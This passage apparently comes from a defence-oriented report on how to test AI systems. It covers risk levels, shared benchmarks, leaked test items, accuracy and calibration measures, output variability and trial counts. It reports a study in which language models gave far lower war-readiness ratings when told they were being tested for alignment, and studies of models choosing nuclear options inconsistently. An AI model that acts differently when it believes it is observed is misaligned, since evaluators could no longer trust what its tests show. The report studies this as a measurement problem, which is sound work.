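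The approval level depends on residual risk, which is the risk that remains if the controls are in place and working as intended. This suits approval decisions but is a poor guide to how much to test. The clinic might count the nurses' checks as a control, assume that they work, and rate the tool as minor. With that low rating, the tool might not need the trial that would have shown nurses skipping names. A department can avoid this by basing the test level on the risk before any controls. Approvers can consider residual risk later, once tests have shown which controls work.

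### A common core and use profiles

The level determines only how much testing a system gets. The common core and the use profiles are meant to make two programmes run the same tests.

A test belongs in the core if a buyer in another programme could use its result and the smallest programme could afford to run it. A reasonable core would require each programme to report:

- the exact version of the model, with its settings and surrounding software;
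- the number of errors of each kind and the number of cases, instead of a single accuracy figure;
- how much the results vary when the test is repeated;
- results under a few changed conditions, and for relevant groups of people;
- a model card and a data card, which records where the data came from and how people labelled it;
- every core test that the programme did not run.

The core standardises the procedure and the form of the report, but it can't set the same task for a crater detector and a summariser. Programmes with similar tasks can also share test data. Comparing or combining scores from different tasks is a separate problem.

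The core also has to be quick. If it took six weeks, it would overrun the department's 30-day target for fielding new models and encourage waivers. Levels and profiles need not delay a new model much, because they depend on how the model will be used and can be ready before the vendor releases it.

#### Who writes a profile and who sets the thresholds

The functional lead for an area is best placed to write its profiles, working with users and an operational test agency. Vendors can comment, but a vendor that wrote the profile could leave out the conditions its product handles badly. Lanus and colleagues suggest sorting the risks under four headings: the phase of the AI's life, the problem it addresses, the type of learning algorithm, and its interactions with people, other equipment and the environment. Considering those interactions would have led the runway programme to the drone's radio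 link. They also point out that much of the testing for older systems still applies, including tests of safety, security and how the parts fit together. So the lead can take part of the profile from the existing tests for drones and map software.

Britain has something similar, a growing library of past uses that lists the ethical concerns that arose for particular military functions and how teams dealt with them. AI Knowledge Tree suggests that teams look through it, then start their own project with a primer of five questions. A library of use profiles could work the same way, although functional leads would have to show vendors enough of it that they know what to build.

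The person who would be accountable for any harm should set the thresholds before seeing any results. For the clinic, this might be its medical director. The functional lead can set a minimum that local officials may raise but not lower. The British directive leaves risk owners to judge whether the evidence is adequate, and requires performance targets to be demonstrated with a confidence that matches the risk of failure.

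AI Knowledge Tree's *Measuring Reliability* says that a system must be at least as reliable as the people or methods it replaces, and that combat may demand a much higher standard than training. Matching their average reliability isn't always enough. For example, engineers on foot and an AI detector might each miss 5% of craters, but nearly all the craters the engineers miss might be tiny, while the detector's misses include the largest. This minimum should therefore apply separately to large craters.

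#### How to record exceptions

The record of skipped tests should separate tests that don't apply, such as a camera test for a summariser, from tests that the programme left out. For each test left out, it should give the reason, the added risk, the official who accepted that risk and the date the exception ends. That official should not be the programme manager. Under the British directive, teams that can't meet a requirement must assess and manage the additional risk, which is a sensible condition to copy. Without an end date, a wartime exception could still be in force years later, when the base has plenty of time to test.

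### Checklists and free choice

A fair objection to a core set of tests is that it will become a checklist, with managers doing only what is on it and vendors tuning their products to pass. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a paper by staff of the CDAO and two research organisations, describes how separate checklists can miss a danger. Security testers look for familiar software flaws, and a safety board confirms that a robot's mechanical parts are reliable. The robot passes both reviews, but neither group checks whether manipulated sensor data could make it move dangerously.

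Kapusta and colleagues instead propose an assurance case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system will achieve its purpose without unacceptable risk. They deliberately leave many details open, including the choice of risk assessment method, so a programme has room to investigate dangers that no checklist mentions. But two runway programmes could each write a sound argument and still produce evidence that nobody can compare. Kapusta and colleagues also complain that inconsistent vocabularies and metrics make the present divisions worse.

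I think losing the ability to compare models is harder to fix than a missing test. A programme can add a test to its profile at any time, but a buyer can't run a common test on a model version the vendor has withdrawn.

A short core set of tests is therefore worth some wasted effort, provided that passing it never counts as approval. Programmes can use the results as evidence in an assurance case, but they still have to argue that the whole system is fit for its use. The central team should compare core results with failures in service and drop any test that doesn't help predict those failures.

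### The three purchases

The numbers of users and the thresholds below are invented, like the purchases themselves.

| | Runway detector | Clinic's tool | Headquarters' summariser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst credible error | Misses a crater, and an aircraft hits it | Misses a patient, whose illness gets worse | Omits a limit on an order, and a unit exceeds it |
| Would people notice in time to undo it? | Probably not | Yes, if doctors still book follow-ups themselves | Probably not for orders; usually for paperwork |
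| Who relies on it? | 40 engineers, and the aircrew | 6 nurses and 10,000 patients | 700 officers |
| Level | 3 | 2 | 3 for orders, 1 for routine paperwork |
| Major system in US law? | No | No | Probably |
| Errors counted in the core | Missed and false craters | Missed and wrongly flagged patients | Omitted and invented points |
| Further tests in the profile | Compressed images, wet concrete, position errors, a night trial with engineers | Results by age group, a month's trial with the nurses | For orders: long documents, annexes, a trial with planted omissions |
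| Example of a threshold | No large crater missed among 299 | Nurses can phone everyone on the list within four weeks | No limit omitted from 299 orders that contain one |
| Who sets it | The base's chief engineer | The medical director | The chief of staff |

The clinic's level depends on its procedures as much as on the tool. If doctors stopped booking follow-ups themselves and left the job to the tool, nobody would notice a missed patient, and the level would rise to 3.

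The threshold is harder to meet than it looks. At 50 calls a week, the nurses can phone 200 people in four weeks. If the tool still finds 180 of the patients who need an appointment, it can wrongly flag only 20 of the other 9,800, or about 0.2%, compared with 5% now. The vendor may not be able to improve the tool that much, in which case the clinic will need more nurses or a longer deadline.

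## Building test data and benchmarks that programmes can share

A threshold such as "no large crater missed among 299" means little until somebody specifies which craters. A detector trained on those craters could pass the test and still fail at the base. If two programmes each pick their own 299, nobody can compare the results.

### The four kinds of dataset

Under the Department of Defense's manual on AI testing, a programme keeps four kinds of data:

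| Dataset | Use | Who may see it |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Developers train the model on it | Developers and testers |
| Validation | Developers check how well the model is learning and adjust its settings | Developers and testers |
| Shared test | Both sides measure the finished model | Developers and testers |
| Independent test | Testers evaluate operational performance | Testers only |

Validation data come from the same population as the training data, and the shared test data may too. A good score on either mainly shows that the detector can handle more photographs of the kind it learned from. The shared test set is still useful for checking that the vendor and the government run the test the same way. If the vendor measures 95% on it and the government measures 88%, they have probably set up the software differently.

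The independent test set can't contain any item from the other three. The programme manager and the test agencies jointly appoint a "trusted agent", who helps the agencies hold the set back. The manual does not specify who the agent should be. Where several programmes share a set, the central team would be a sensible choice, because separate agents for each programme would probably build separate sets.

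The independent test set must include familiar cases, unfamiliar cases and faulty inputs. If the vendor trained the runway detector on photographs from three desert bases, new craters at those bases would be familiar cases. Unfamiliar cases might include snow, another type of concrete, or a munition that leaves a different crater. A faulty input might be a photograph that is half blank because the radio link dropped. If the test set has none of these, the department won't learn how the detector handles them until after an attack. Testers should report results for familiar and unfamiliar cases separately, because a single average depends on how many unfamiliar cases the set contains.

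The manual also provides for the independent set to grow, and programmes should include this in their requirements and test plans. The set needs to grow because new munitions appear and failures in service show what the first version left out. But results on a bigger set can't be compared with last year's. A simple fix is to number each version and keep part of the set unchanged, so that testers can compare old and new detectors on that part.

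Developers commonly set aside 10 to 30% of their data for testing, according to the Department of Defense's guidebook, and may split off an independent set from that portion. This takes little effort, but it yields only cases like those in the training data, and they may be less independent than they look. A drone's photographs overlap, so the same crater might appear in five of them. If a developer assigns photographs at random, three of those could go into training and two into the test. Assigning all the photographs of a base to either training or testing avoids this.

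The manual does not cover generative AI, so it doesn't require an independent test set for the headquarters' summariser, but the summariser still needs one. Vendors rarely disclose all of a commercial language model's training data, so testers can't check whether it includes the test documents. The safest test documents are ones that officers wrote after the model's training ended and that never left the department's networks.

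### From mission task to pilot

Evaluators should decide why they are testing before they choose a test, according to *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The guide, which comes from the European Union and nine countries, including the US and the UK, is for people who use existing benchmarks, but most of its advice also suits people who build them. For the runway detector, the mission task might be to find a usable landing strip in compressed drone photographs within fifteen minutes of an attack. Writing out the task makes it clear that the benchmark needs compressed photographs and a time limit.

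The next step is to split the task into measurable parts: finding damage, ignoring shadows, judging size and plotting position. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) recommends measuring such parts separately. In a combined score, a high detection rate could hide a map error of several metres.

The builders should then collect cases by listing the conditions that make the task harder or easier, gathering photographs for each, and choosing among them at random. Using whatever photographs are already available is riskier. Bean and colleagues give the example of a maths exam that bars calculators and so uses numbers that make the arithmetic easy. A model could do well on that exam and then fail with larger numbers. Photographs from a base's annual exercise may have a similar flaw, because the exercise won't include digging real craters in a working runway.

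#### Scoring rules

Benchmark builders should write the scoring rules before anyone sees a model's output, and the rules should reflect how much each kind of error would harm the mission. The Department of Defense's guidebook describes an imaginary chemical-agent detector whose contractor earns a bonus for detecting attacks. Training then penalises missed attacks so heavily that false alarms increase, and troops may find the detector unusable.

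NIST's *Public Safety Visual Event Recognition* (2026), a three-page test specification, shows how much the weights matter. A model looks at three still frames from a video and answers yes or no to whether they show an emergency. NIST sets the cost of a false alarm at 20 times that of a miss and assumes that an emergency is happening 1% of the time. The score, where lower is better, works out as

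score = miss rate + 1,980 × false-alarm rate,

because 20 × 0.99 ÷ 0.01 is 1,980. A model that always answers no misses every emergency and scores exactly 1. The test has 3,000 sets of frames, so a single false alarm adds at least 0.66. Two false alarms therefore make a model score worse than one that never raises an alarm at all.

Those weights might suit a dispatcher with hundreds of cameras to watch but would be badly wrong for an air base, where a miss does far more harm than a false alarm. Programmes that disagree about weights can still share a benchmark if their reports count each kind of error separately, as the common core would require. Each buyer can then calculate a score with its own weights.

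Summaries need a different kind of rule. Staff officers could list the points each summary must contain, and a grader could count the omissions. A language model can do this cheaply, but the International Network advises checking automatic grades against human judgements on a representative sample. It also warns that automation biases evaluation towards whatever a machine can score easily. The summariser might be scored on how many words its summary shares with a reference summary, and that number would barely change if it left out the limit on an order.

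#### Labels, baselines and the pilot

At least two engineers should label each photograph independently, using the best evidence available, such as the uncompressed original and measurements on the ground. The detector gets only the compressed version. NIST similarly had its annotators watch whole videos, although the model receives three frames. This gives good labels, but somebody should check that the frames contain enough evidence for a right answer. The labelling rules then go into the data card. NIST has drafted templates for documenting datasets and models, according to CADE's *NIST seeks public feedback on draft guidance for AI documentation*. Programmes could adapt these rather than each inventing a form.

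A score is hard to interpret without a baseline. Engineers should do the same task with the same photographs and time limit. If they find 93% of the damage, a vendor's 92% looks respectable. The builders should also run an open model, which anybody can download and keep unchanged. Any programme can rerun it years later, and a different score would suggest that the test setup had changed. Another useful baseline is a tool that does nothing. At the clinic, a tool that flagged nobody would classify 98% of the 10,000 records correctly, compared with 95% for the tool the clinic bought.

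Finally, the builders pilot the benchmark on several models of different quality. They should read the items that every model failed, since the label or the scoring may be wrong. Items that every model passes belong in a separate pass-or-fail section. They don't help rank vendors, but a department still needs to know that a detector handles easy cases, such as a large crater in full sunshine.

### Whether the score measures what it is named for

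Construct validity is the degree to which a score supports the claim people base on it. The summariser's vendor tested it on public articles and reported a score for "summarisation". The headquarters took this to mean that the model could shorten orders without losing anything important, which the vendor hadn't tested.

Bean and colleagues looked for this problem in published benchmarks for language models, starting with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences up to 2024. A keyword search cut these to 2,189, a language model screened those down to 522, and 29 experts read the rest and kept 445. Of these papers, 78.2% defined what the benchmark was meant to measure, but 47.8% of the definitions covered contested ideas such as harmlessness. Only 53.4% gave evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to, and 16.0% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty when comparing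 models. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks.

The percentages are less precise than their decimal places suggest, because when a second expert also reviewed 46 of the papers, agreement averaged 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies publish outside these conferences. Still, the shortfalls are large enough that a defence department shouldn't adopt a benchmark just because a good conference accepted it.

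Checking a benchmark's definition isn't enough, because the benchmark may still measure something else. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared how 48 benchmarks ranked 53 models, after dropping eight other benchmarks that barely separated the models or had formatting problems. Reasoning and knowledge benchmarks gave such similar rankings that they may not be measuring different abilities. Safety benchmarks with the same label, such as refusing harmful requests, often ranked the models differently. Two benchmarks were also more likely to give similar rankings if they shared a scoring format than if they shared a subject.

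BBQ, a widely used bias benchmark, may partly measure reasoning ability. In one question, John and Maria often go to the gym together, and the model is asked who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model that picks John may be biased or may just reason badly. BBQ accuracy scores correlated more closely with scores on reasoning benchmarks than with scores on other bias benchmarks.

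Unrelated benchmarks can look alike in these comparisons because a generally better model tends to do better on everything. Weak agreement may also mean that a subject such as safety has several distinct parts, rather than that any benchmark is faulty. Still, the method takes little work to copy, because Desai and colleagues published each model's results. A central team could run a new summarising benchmark on some of the same models and see which existing benchmarks it resembles. It should also have officers rate real summaries from those models. If the benchmark and the officers rank the models differently, the benchmark needs more work.

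### How shared test data go wrong

#### Leaked test items

A leaked item inflates the score of any model that trained on it. Leaks are often accidental. For example, a contractor might post some sample questions online, where a developer's software collects them with the rest of the web. tianpan.co's *The benchmark leak* (2026), an engineering blog post, explains how to catch such accidents with a canary string, a long random code that the builders put in every copy of the benchmark. If a model assigns that code a much higher probability than other random codes of the same length, it has probably trained on the benchmark. A developer can defeat the check by deleting the code.

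A second set of questions, of the same kind and difficulty but written after the model's training data ended, is harder to get around. A model that scores 90% on the old questions and 75% on the new ones has probably memorised some answers. Bean and colleagues point to such a drop, a significant one, on new questions resembling GSM8K, a popular set of school maths problems. The new questions have to be of a familiar kind because unfamiliar ones would lower the score even if no answers had leaked.

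In February 2026, OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, a leading benchmark of programming tasks, because leaks were increasingly contaminating it (*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026). OpenAI also audited the 27.6% of tasks that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of those had tests that rejected working code, or about one task in six across the whole benchmark. A perfect programmer might therefore have scored only 84%, and the best model had already reached 80.9%.

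The central team can slow leaks by keeping the items on government computers, limiting how often a vendor may take the test, and returning only totals. A vendor that gets a result for every photograph can tune its detector to the set without seeing the photographs. When testers have to send items to a model on the vendor's servers, the contract should forbid the vendor from keeping them. Even with these measures, items become less useful over time, so the team needs a budget to replace them.

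#### Labels that disagree

Suppose two engineers sort 100 dark patches into craters and stains and agree on 90. Two people guessing at random would agree on about 50. The engineers therefore reached 40 of the 50 possible agreements beyond chance, or 0.8 on the scale Bean and colleagues used. A much lower figure usually means the labelling rule is vague. For example, one engineer may count filled craters while the other doesn't. The builders can rewrite the rule, have both engineers relabel the photographs, and ask a third to settle any remaining disagreements.

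Some disagreement reflects real differences in judgement, though. For example, experienced officers may differ on whether a minor annex belongs in a one-page summary. Accepting only one answer would mark down a summariser whose output matches a reasonable minority view, so it is better to record the split and give partial credit.

#### Missing conditions

A large dataset can still have gaps. Three surfaces, two light levels and two levels of compression make 12 combinations. A set of 2,000 photographs might include hundreds of wet runways and hundreds taken at night but none of a wet runway at night. The Department of Defense's manual suggests measuring how well the test data cover the combinations found in the operating environment, and how far the test data differ from the training data. A table counting the photographs of each combination is enough to start with. The base can then fill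 the gaps, for example by hosing down a taxiway after dark and photographing it.

The set also needs plenty of photographs of undamaged runway, because if every test photograph contains a crater, nobody will notice when a detector finds craters everywhere. The department's guidebook uses the word "giraffing" for a model that reports giraffes in pictures without any, because its training data contained too many.

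#### Simulated data unlike the field

Many of the test images will come from simulation, because bases can't crater their runways to produce real ones. A detector can learn a simulator's quirks, such as crater edges that are too clean, and then do badly on real damage. The guidebook recommends using principal components analysis, a statistical technique, to compare the main patterns of variation in the real and simulated data, and watching for a gap between the detector's scores on the two. Even if the simulated data pass the statistical comparison, the detector may still do badly on real damage, because nobody knows in advance which details it will rely on.

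Testers should therefore report simulated results separately and keep at least a small set of real photographs to check them against. They should also avoid testing with the simulator that the vendor used for training, since its quirks would help the detector pass. The rule that each approval holds only for a stated use also applies here, because images that work for testing daylight cameras may be useless for infrared ones.

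#### Classified data

Security rules can prevent programmes from pooling data, for example because photographs of real damage might show an enemy how well its weapons worked. Programmes on different networks then build their own test sets, so two scores under the same benchmark name come from different photographs. Programmes can instead share an unclassified version, but removing too much sensitive detail makes the test so easy that every detector passes.

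Programmes that can't share data can still share the task, the labelling rules, the scoring software and the form of the data card. Each network then holds its own test set, built to the same specification, and testers run the model there. Running the same open model on every network shows how the sets compare. If it scores 80% on the unclassified set and 65% on the secret one, the secret set is harder, and a vendor's 70% there may be a better result than a rival's 75% on the unclassified set. If several models rank in the same order on both sets, the department can use the unclassified set to screen vendors that have no clearance. If they don't, the department shouldn't base a purchase for secret work on the unclassified scores. Results may need protection too, because an enemy could use a list of the conditions in which a detector fails.

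The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* proposes a central repository of benchmarks under the CDAO, with common metrics and lessons from earlier tests. An unclassified catalogue of recipes would be a good first version. Where secrecy allows, it could also list the classified sets and whom to ask about them, so that staff at a second air base would at least know that someone had already labelled several thousand craters.

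### What to borrow from NIST's tests on unseen data

NIST's evaluation platform, announced in July 2026, solves some of these problems for civilian uses. The agency's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) Overview & Road Map* (2026) describes two ways to take part. Data providers submit a task and a dataset that nobody else can access, and learn how leading models perform on it. Model providers submit a model and learn how it compares with others on the same data. NIST runs the tests in an isolated environment so that nobody can train on the data, and publishes each score with a measure of its uncertainty.

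The programme is still small: it began with three tests and results from a single model. NIST's *AITE Overview* lists 641 trials on images from quantum dots (tiny devices that trap single electrons), 10,000 on human genetic variants, and 3,000 on public emergencies. All three tests give the model images and text, and none covers a task like summarising a long document. NIST hopes to reach hundreds of tests in four phases but has set no fixed dates.

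The bargain with data providers is the most useful thing for a defence department to copy, because it would give programme managers a reason to build test sets that others can use. An air base that contributed 3,000 labelled photographs would get scores for every detector that vendors submitted, without running the tests itself. NIST's short specifications are also worth copying because they give the task, the source of the labels, the exact input, the scoring formula and the treatment of uncertainty in one place. A second team could find most of what it needs to repeat the test there.

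A defence department would have to change other features of NIST's testing. Participation is voluntary, so a vendor with a weak detector can stay away, but the department could make the test a condition of bidding. NIST tests models in the order they arrive, which would be a poor rule in wartime. It publishes results and protects data as controlled unclassified information, a category for sensitive material below the classified levels. Secret test data would need a separate platform with restricted results.

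The department could also use NIST's platform directly for unclassified tasks, and Section 1533 already requires procedures for using other agencies' assessments. It would have to compete for a place, because in the early phases NIST will choose data providers by how easy and valuable their tests would be to add. A good result would not replace the department's own trials. NIST's *FAQs* warn against expecting performance on the current tasks to carry over to new data and tasks, so a detector that did well on photographs from one base would still need testing on photographs from another.

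## Measuring accuracy and reliability the same way each time

Two programmes can share a test set and still report figures that don't match. One might report the share of craters that its detector found, while the other reports the share of its detections that were craters. One might ask a language model each question once, while the other asks five times and keeps the best answer. So common tests need agreed formulas and procedures as well as shared data.

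### Accuracy, precision, recall and calibration

A confusion matrix counts a tool's right and wrong answers by type. This is the matrix for the clinic's tool:

| | Tool flags the patient | Tool doesn't flag the patient | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needs an appointment | 180 true positives (TP) | 20 false negatives (FN) | 200 |
| Doesn't need one | 490 false positives (FP) | 9,310 true negatives (TN) | 9,800 |

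Three common measures come from these four numbers:

| Measure | Formula | Clinic's tool | What it hides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) ÷ all cases | 94.9% | Which kind of error the tool makes |
| Precision | TP ÷ (TP + FP) | 26.9% | The patients it missed |
| Recall | TP ÷ (TP + FN) | 90% | The patients it wrongly flagged |

Accuracy misleads most when the thing to find is rare. The tool that flagged nobody, for example, still classified 98% of the records correctly. Precision and recall avoid this problem but leave out true negatives. Where those matter, testers should add the false-alarm rate, FP ÷ (FP + TN), which is 5% here.

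Precision also depends on the mix of cases. If 1,000 of the 10,000 patients needed an appointment, the same tool, with the same recall and false-alarm rate, would flag 900 people correctly and 450 wrongly, giving a precision of 67%. A second clinic therefore can't rely on the first clinic's precision, but it can work out its own if the report gives all four counts.

Some testers combine precision and recall in an F1 score, which is 2TP ÷ (2TP + FP + FN). The clinic's tool scores 0.41. A tool that found only 54 of the 200 patients and wrongly flagged 7 would get the same score, although it would miss 146 patients instead of 20. The Department of Defense's guidebook warns that few decision makers would consider two such tools equally good.

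The measures need small adjustments for the other two purchases. Testers cannot count the places on a runway where the detector correctly reported no crater. Without that count of true negatives, they cannot calculate a meaningful accuracy, but they can report recall, precision and the number of false craters per photograph. For the summariser, recall is the share of required points that appear in the summary, and precision is the share of the summary's statements that the document supports.

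Many tools also attach a confidence to each answer. Calibration is how closely that confidence matches the share of answers that turn out right. Testers sort the answers into bins by confidence and average the gaps:

calibration error = sum over bins of (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |share right − mean confidence|

If the clinic's tool gave 100 patients an 80% chance of needing an appointment and 60 of them needed one, that bin would have a gap of 20 percentage points.

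A tool can be perfectly calibrated and still be no help. A tool that gave every patient a 2% chance would have no calibration error, because 200 of 10,000 patients do need an appointment, but the nurses wouldn't know whom to phone. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, therefore also measure discrimination. For the clinic, this would mean pairing each patient who needs an appointment with each who doesn't, and counting how often the tool gives the first a higher chance. The paper also uses the Brier score, the average squared gap between the confidence and the outcome (1 or 0). When cases are rare, an unhelpful tool can still get a good Brier score. The 2% tool would get about 0.02, where 0 is perfect.

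Wrong answer keys especially distort measurements of calibration, because a model that confidently gives the right answer looks overconfident when the key is wrong. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) reports that nearly every model's confidence scores improved once researchers removed the known faulty tasks from a customer-service benchmark. Testers should check the labels before concluding that a model is overconfident.

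### What to fix before testing a language model

A classifier such as the clinic's tool usually gives the same output for the same record. A language model's output depends on many choices that a score alone doesn't reveal, so the protocol has to fix and record them:

- the exact version of the model, and the company whose servers run it;
- the settings, including the temperature (how much randomness goes into choosing each word), the reasoning effort and the limit on length;
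- the full instructions, including any text that the office's software adds to the user's question;
- the documents and tools the model can use, and whether it can search the internet;
- whether the vendor's safeguards are on;
- the number of runs for each item, and how testers combine them;
- the scoring rules, and the version and instructions of any AI grader.

The server matters because different providers can serve the same model with materially different capabilities, according to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. One may accept only shorter documents, or store the model's numbers less precisely to save money. The Network advises evaluators to try a few items first and investigate if the results are far from the developer's published scores. It also advises them to keep every input and output, since they can't later work out what went wrong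 from an average.

Small changes in the instructions can have large effects on a model's answers. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models to rate from 0 to 100 how willing they would be to start a war, given forecasts such as the chance of success and the number of civilian victims. Half the time, he added one sentence at the start saying that the model was being tested for alignment with human values. With that sentence, every model's rating was lower, and the average fell from 20.7 to 7.3. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's rating fell from 26.8 to almost zero.

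The scenario was artificial, and the experiment does not show which answer a model would give in real use. But two programmes' tests could easily differ by one such sentence without anyone noticing. The safest choice is to test with the instructions the office will actually use and leave out anything that indicates that it is a test.

The United States does not yet have a settled standard to copy. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft guide, AI 800-2, in January 2026 and invited comments until 31 March. The International Network's guide still cited the draft that July. Princeton University researchers say the draft discusses the number of runs mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty, and they want repeated runs to be a basic requirement. They are probably right for a defence department, at least for tools whose answers people will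 act on.

### Why answers vary

A language model writes by giving a probability to each possible next word, or piece of a word, and choosing one. At a temperature setting above zero, the choice is partly random, so two runs can diverge at any point. Runs often differ even at temperature zero, where the software always picks the most likely word. This happens because the vendor's servers process several customers' requests together, which can change the order in which the chips add numbers and therefore how they round them. If two words are almost equally likely, the rounding may determine which one is picked, and everything after that word can change too.

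Rewording a question directly changes the probabilities of a model's possible answers. Even with all randomness removed, the model could give different answers to two officers who phrased the same request differently.

Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024) found both kinds of variation in an early military study, *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*. They gave five models a fictional crisis between the US and China over Taiwan and asked what the president should do. They collected 20 answers in each simulation and used software to score how much each pair differed in meaning, from 0 for identical texts to about 1 for unrelated ones. For comparison, replacing words with synonyms gave an average score of 0.08, and changing a text's meaning gave 0.37. They took 0.25 as the point where the meaning had probably changed.

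All five models scored above it. In one pair of answers from GPT-4, which scored 0.73, the model advised withdrawing a destroyer for repairs in the first and spending $200 million to speed up the delivery of automated defences in the second. Shrivastava and colleagues then set the temperature to zero and reworded the briefing in 20 equivalent ways. The answers still varied, and for most models they varied about as much as they had at a temperature of 0.2.

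The study is limited because it used one crisis, four of its five models came from OpenAI, and all five are now long out of date. Its score measures how much recommendations differ, not how good they are, and two different recommendations can both be sensible.

Newer models still vary on this kind of question. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) put 151 scenarios to eight models, changed details such as the country involved, and ran each of the resulting 9,514 prompts five times. On prompts about escalating a crisis, all five runs gave the same answer only 43% of the time, and the rate ranged from 25% for DeepSeek to 72% for Gemini. On 24% of these prompts, a model chose a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and a non-nuclear option in others. The researchers shuffled the options for each run, which may explain some of the disagreement, although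 they found that position had only a small effect on escalation answers.

Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation, but it also chose to use nuclear weapons most often, in 1.9% of its answers. A department would therefore need to check what a model recommends as well as how consistently it recommends it.

Tasks with a definite right answer seem to produce less variation between runs. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did 50 computer tasks five times each. In one set-up, it got full marks every time on 40 tasks and never got full marks on 5, so only the remaining 5 had mixed results.

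### Average success and repeated success

An overall score can stay steady while individual results change. In *Unsatz* (2026), a test of scientific discovery, agents solved about the same percentage of problems in each run. But when two of them tried every problem twice more, they succeeded in only 49 of 70 new attempts at problems they had already solved. A steady average therefore gives little assurance to staff officers, who see one summary of one document.

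Suppose the summariser has a 90% chance of producing an acceptable summary of any document, and each run is independent. Over eight runs, the chance that all the summaries are acceptable is 0.9⁸, or 43%, and the chance that at least one is acceptable is more than 99.9999%. Two vendors could therefore publish scores of 100% and 43% for the same model if one reports its best attempt and the other requires every attempt to succeed.

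A 90% average could also mean that the summariser always succeeds on the same 90% of documents and always fails on the rest, in which case 90% of documents would pass all eight runs. If the failures always involve long annexes, the headquarters can send those documents to a person. If the failures are random, it could run the model several times and have an officer look at any document whose summaries disagree. Testers can't distinguish the two cases with a single run.

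In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), 24 of 87 tasks passed at least once in five runs, but only 12 passed every time. The other 12 passed in some runs and failed in others, so their successes were partly luck.

Rabanser and colleagues score how consistently a model performs when it repeats a task. If *p* is the share of runs in which the model succeeds, its consistency on that task is (2*p* − 1)². This is 1 if the model always succeeds or always fails, 0 if it succeeds half the time, and 0.36 if it succeeds in four runs out of five. The model's overall consistency is the average over all tasks. Because a model that failed every time would also score 1, the figure is only useful alongside accuracy.

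Researchers ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on each task in two benchmarks. Accuracy rose much faster than the overall reliability score, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Two benchmarks are a narrow base, but the result is a good reason not to assume that a vendor's more accurate new model is also more reliable.

One overall reliability score combines consistency with resistance to changed conditions and the quality of a model's confidence. AI Knowledge Tree, the British training resource, also lists fluency, learning over time and ethical alignment among the things to consider in reliability testing. A single "reliability score" could therefore cover very different things. A common report should name each measure separately and, for consistency, state how many items passed in every run, in only some runs and in none.

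#### More runs or more items

Repeating items is a good way to measure consistency but a poor way to pin down an average. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, the variance of one model's scores was 0.143 between tasks and 0.040 between runs of the same task. If the summariser's scores varied in the same way, testing it on *n* documents with *k* runs each would give a standard error of

√((0.143 + 0.040 ÷ *k*) ÷ *n*).

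The 95% margin is about 1.96 times the standard error. With 400 documents and one run each, the margin is 4.2 points. Running each document five times reduces it only to 3.8 points. Running 2,000 documents once each takes the same number of summaries but reduces the margin to 1.9 points. A sensible compromise is to run every item once and repeat a random sample five or more times. High-risk uses, such as summarising orders, may justify repeating every item.

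These margins apply to documents like those in the test. If testers only want to know how the model does on those exact 400 documents, the choice of documents adds no uncertainty, and the margin for a single run falls to about 2 points. NIST calls accuracy on the exact test items benchmark accuracy, and accuracy across similar items generalised accuracy. Its *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* presents a report by Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026). Keller and colleagues tested 22 models on three benchmarks and found that some pairs may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy. A headquarters will never summarise the test documents again, so it should nearly always ask for the generalised figure.

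Keller and colleagues also recommend a more advanced method, the generalised linear mixed model, which estimates the difficulty of each question along with the ability of each model. It often gives narrower margins but relies on more assumptions. A small programme can use the simple formula, and the central team could apply the mixed model later if programmes send it their results for each question.

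### How many trials a claim needs

The detector's threshold of no misses among 299 large craters rests on the chance, (1 − *p*)ⁿ, that a detector with a miss rate of *p* finds all *n* craters. Keeping that chance to 5% or less requires

*n* ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − *p*).

For a miss rate of 1%, the formula gives 298.1, so the test needs 299 craters. For 0.1%, it needs 2,995. Dividing 3 by the miss rate gives a quick approximation.

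A test can allow one miss if the plan says so from the start, but it then needs 473 craters to support the same claim of a miss rate below 1%. If testers instead let a vendor try again after a failure, a pass no longer supports that claim. A detector that misses exactly 1% of craters has a 5% chance of passing the 299-crater test in one attempt, but a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts, even with new craters each time.

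The test also often fails detectors that meet the limit. A detector that misses only 0.5% of craters, half the limit, would pass about 22% of the time, and one that misses 0.1% would pass about 74% of the time. A department that sets a limit of 1% is in practice asking vendors for a much lower miss rate, and should expect to pay more for it.

The calculation assumes that the trials are independent, that the failure rate is constant, that the test cases resemble those in the field, that the grader notices every failure, and that the product doesn't change afterwards. Any of these assumptions can fail in field use.

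Independence is the easiest to overlook. Suppose a test uses 300 craters, but they come from 30 drone flights with ten craters each. Craters from one flight share the same light, camera and weather, so the detector tends to find or miss them together. If the correlation within a flight is 0.3, the 300 craters carry about as much information as 81 independent ones:

300 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.3) ≈ 81.

If the test finds no misses, it supports a claim that the miss rate is below about 3.6%, but not that it is below 1%. Similarly, running the summariser ten times on 30 orders doesn't give 300 independent trials.

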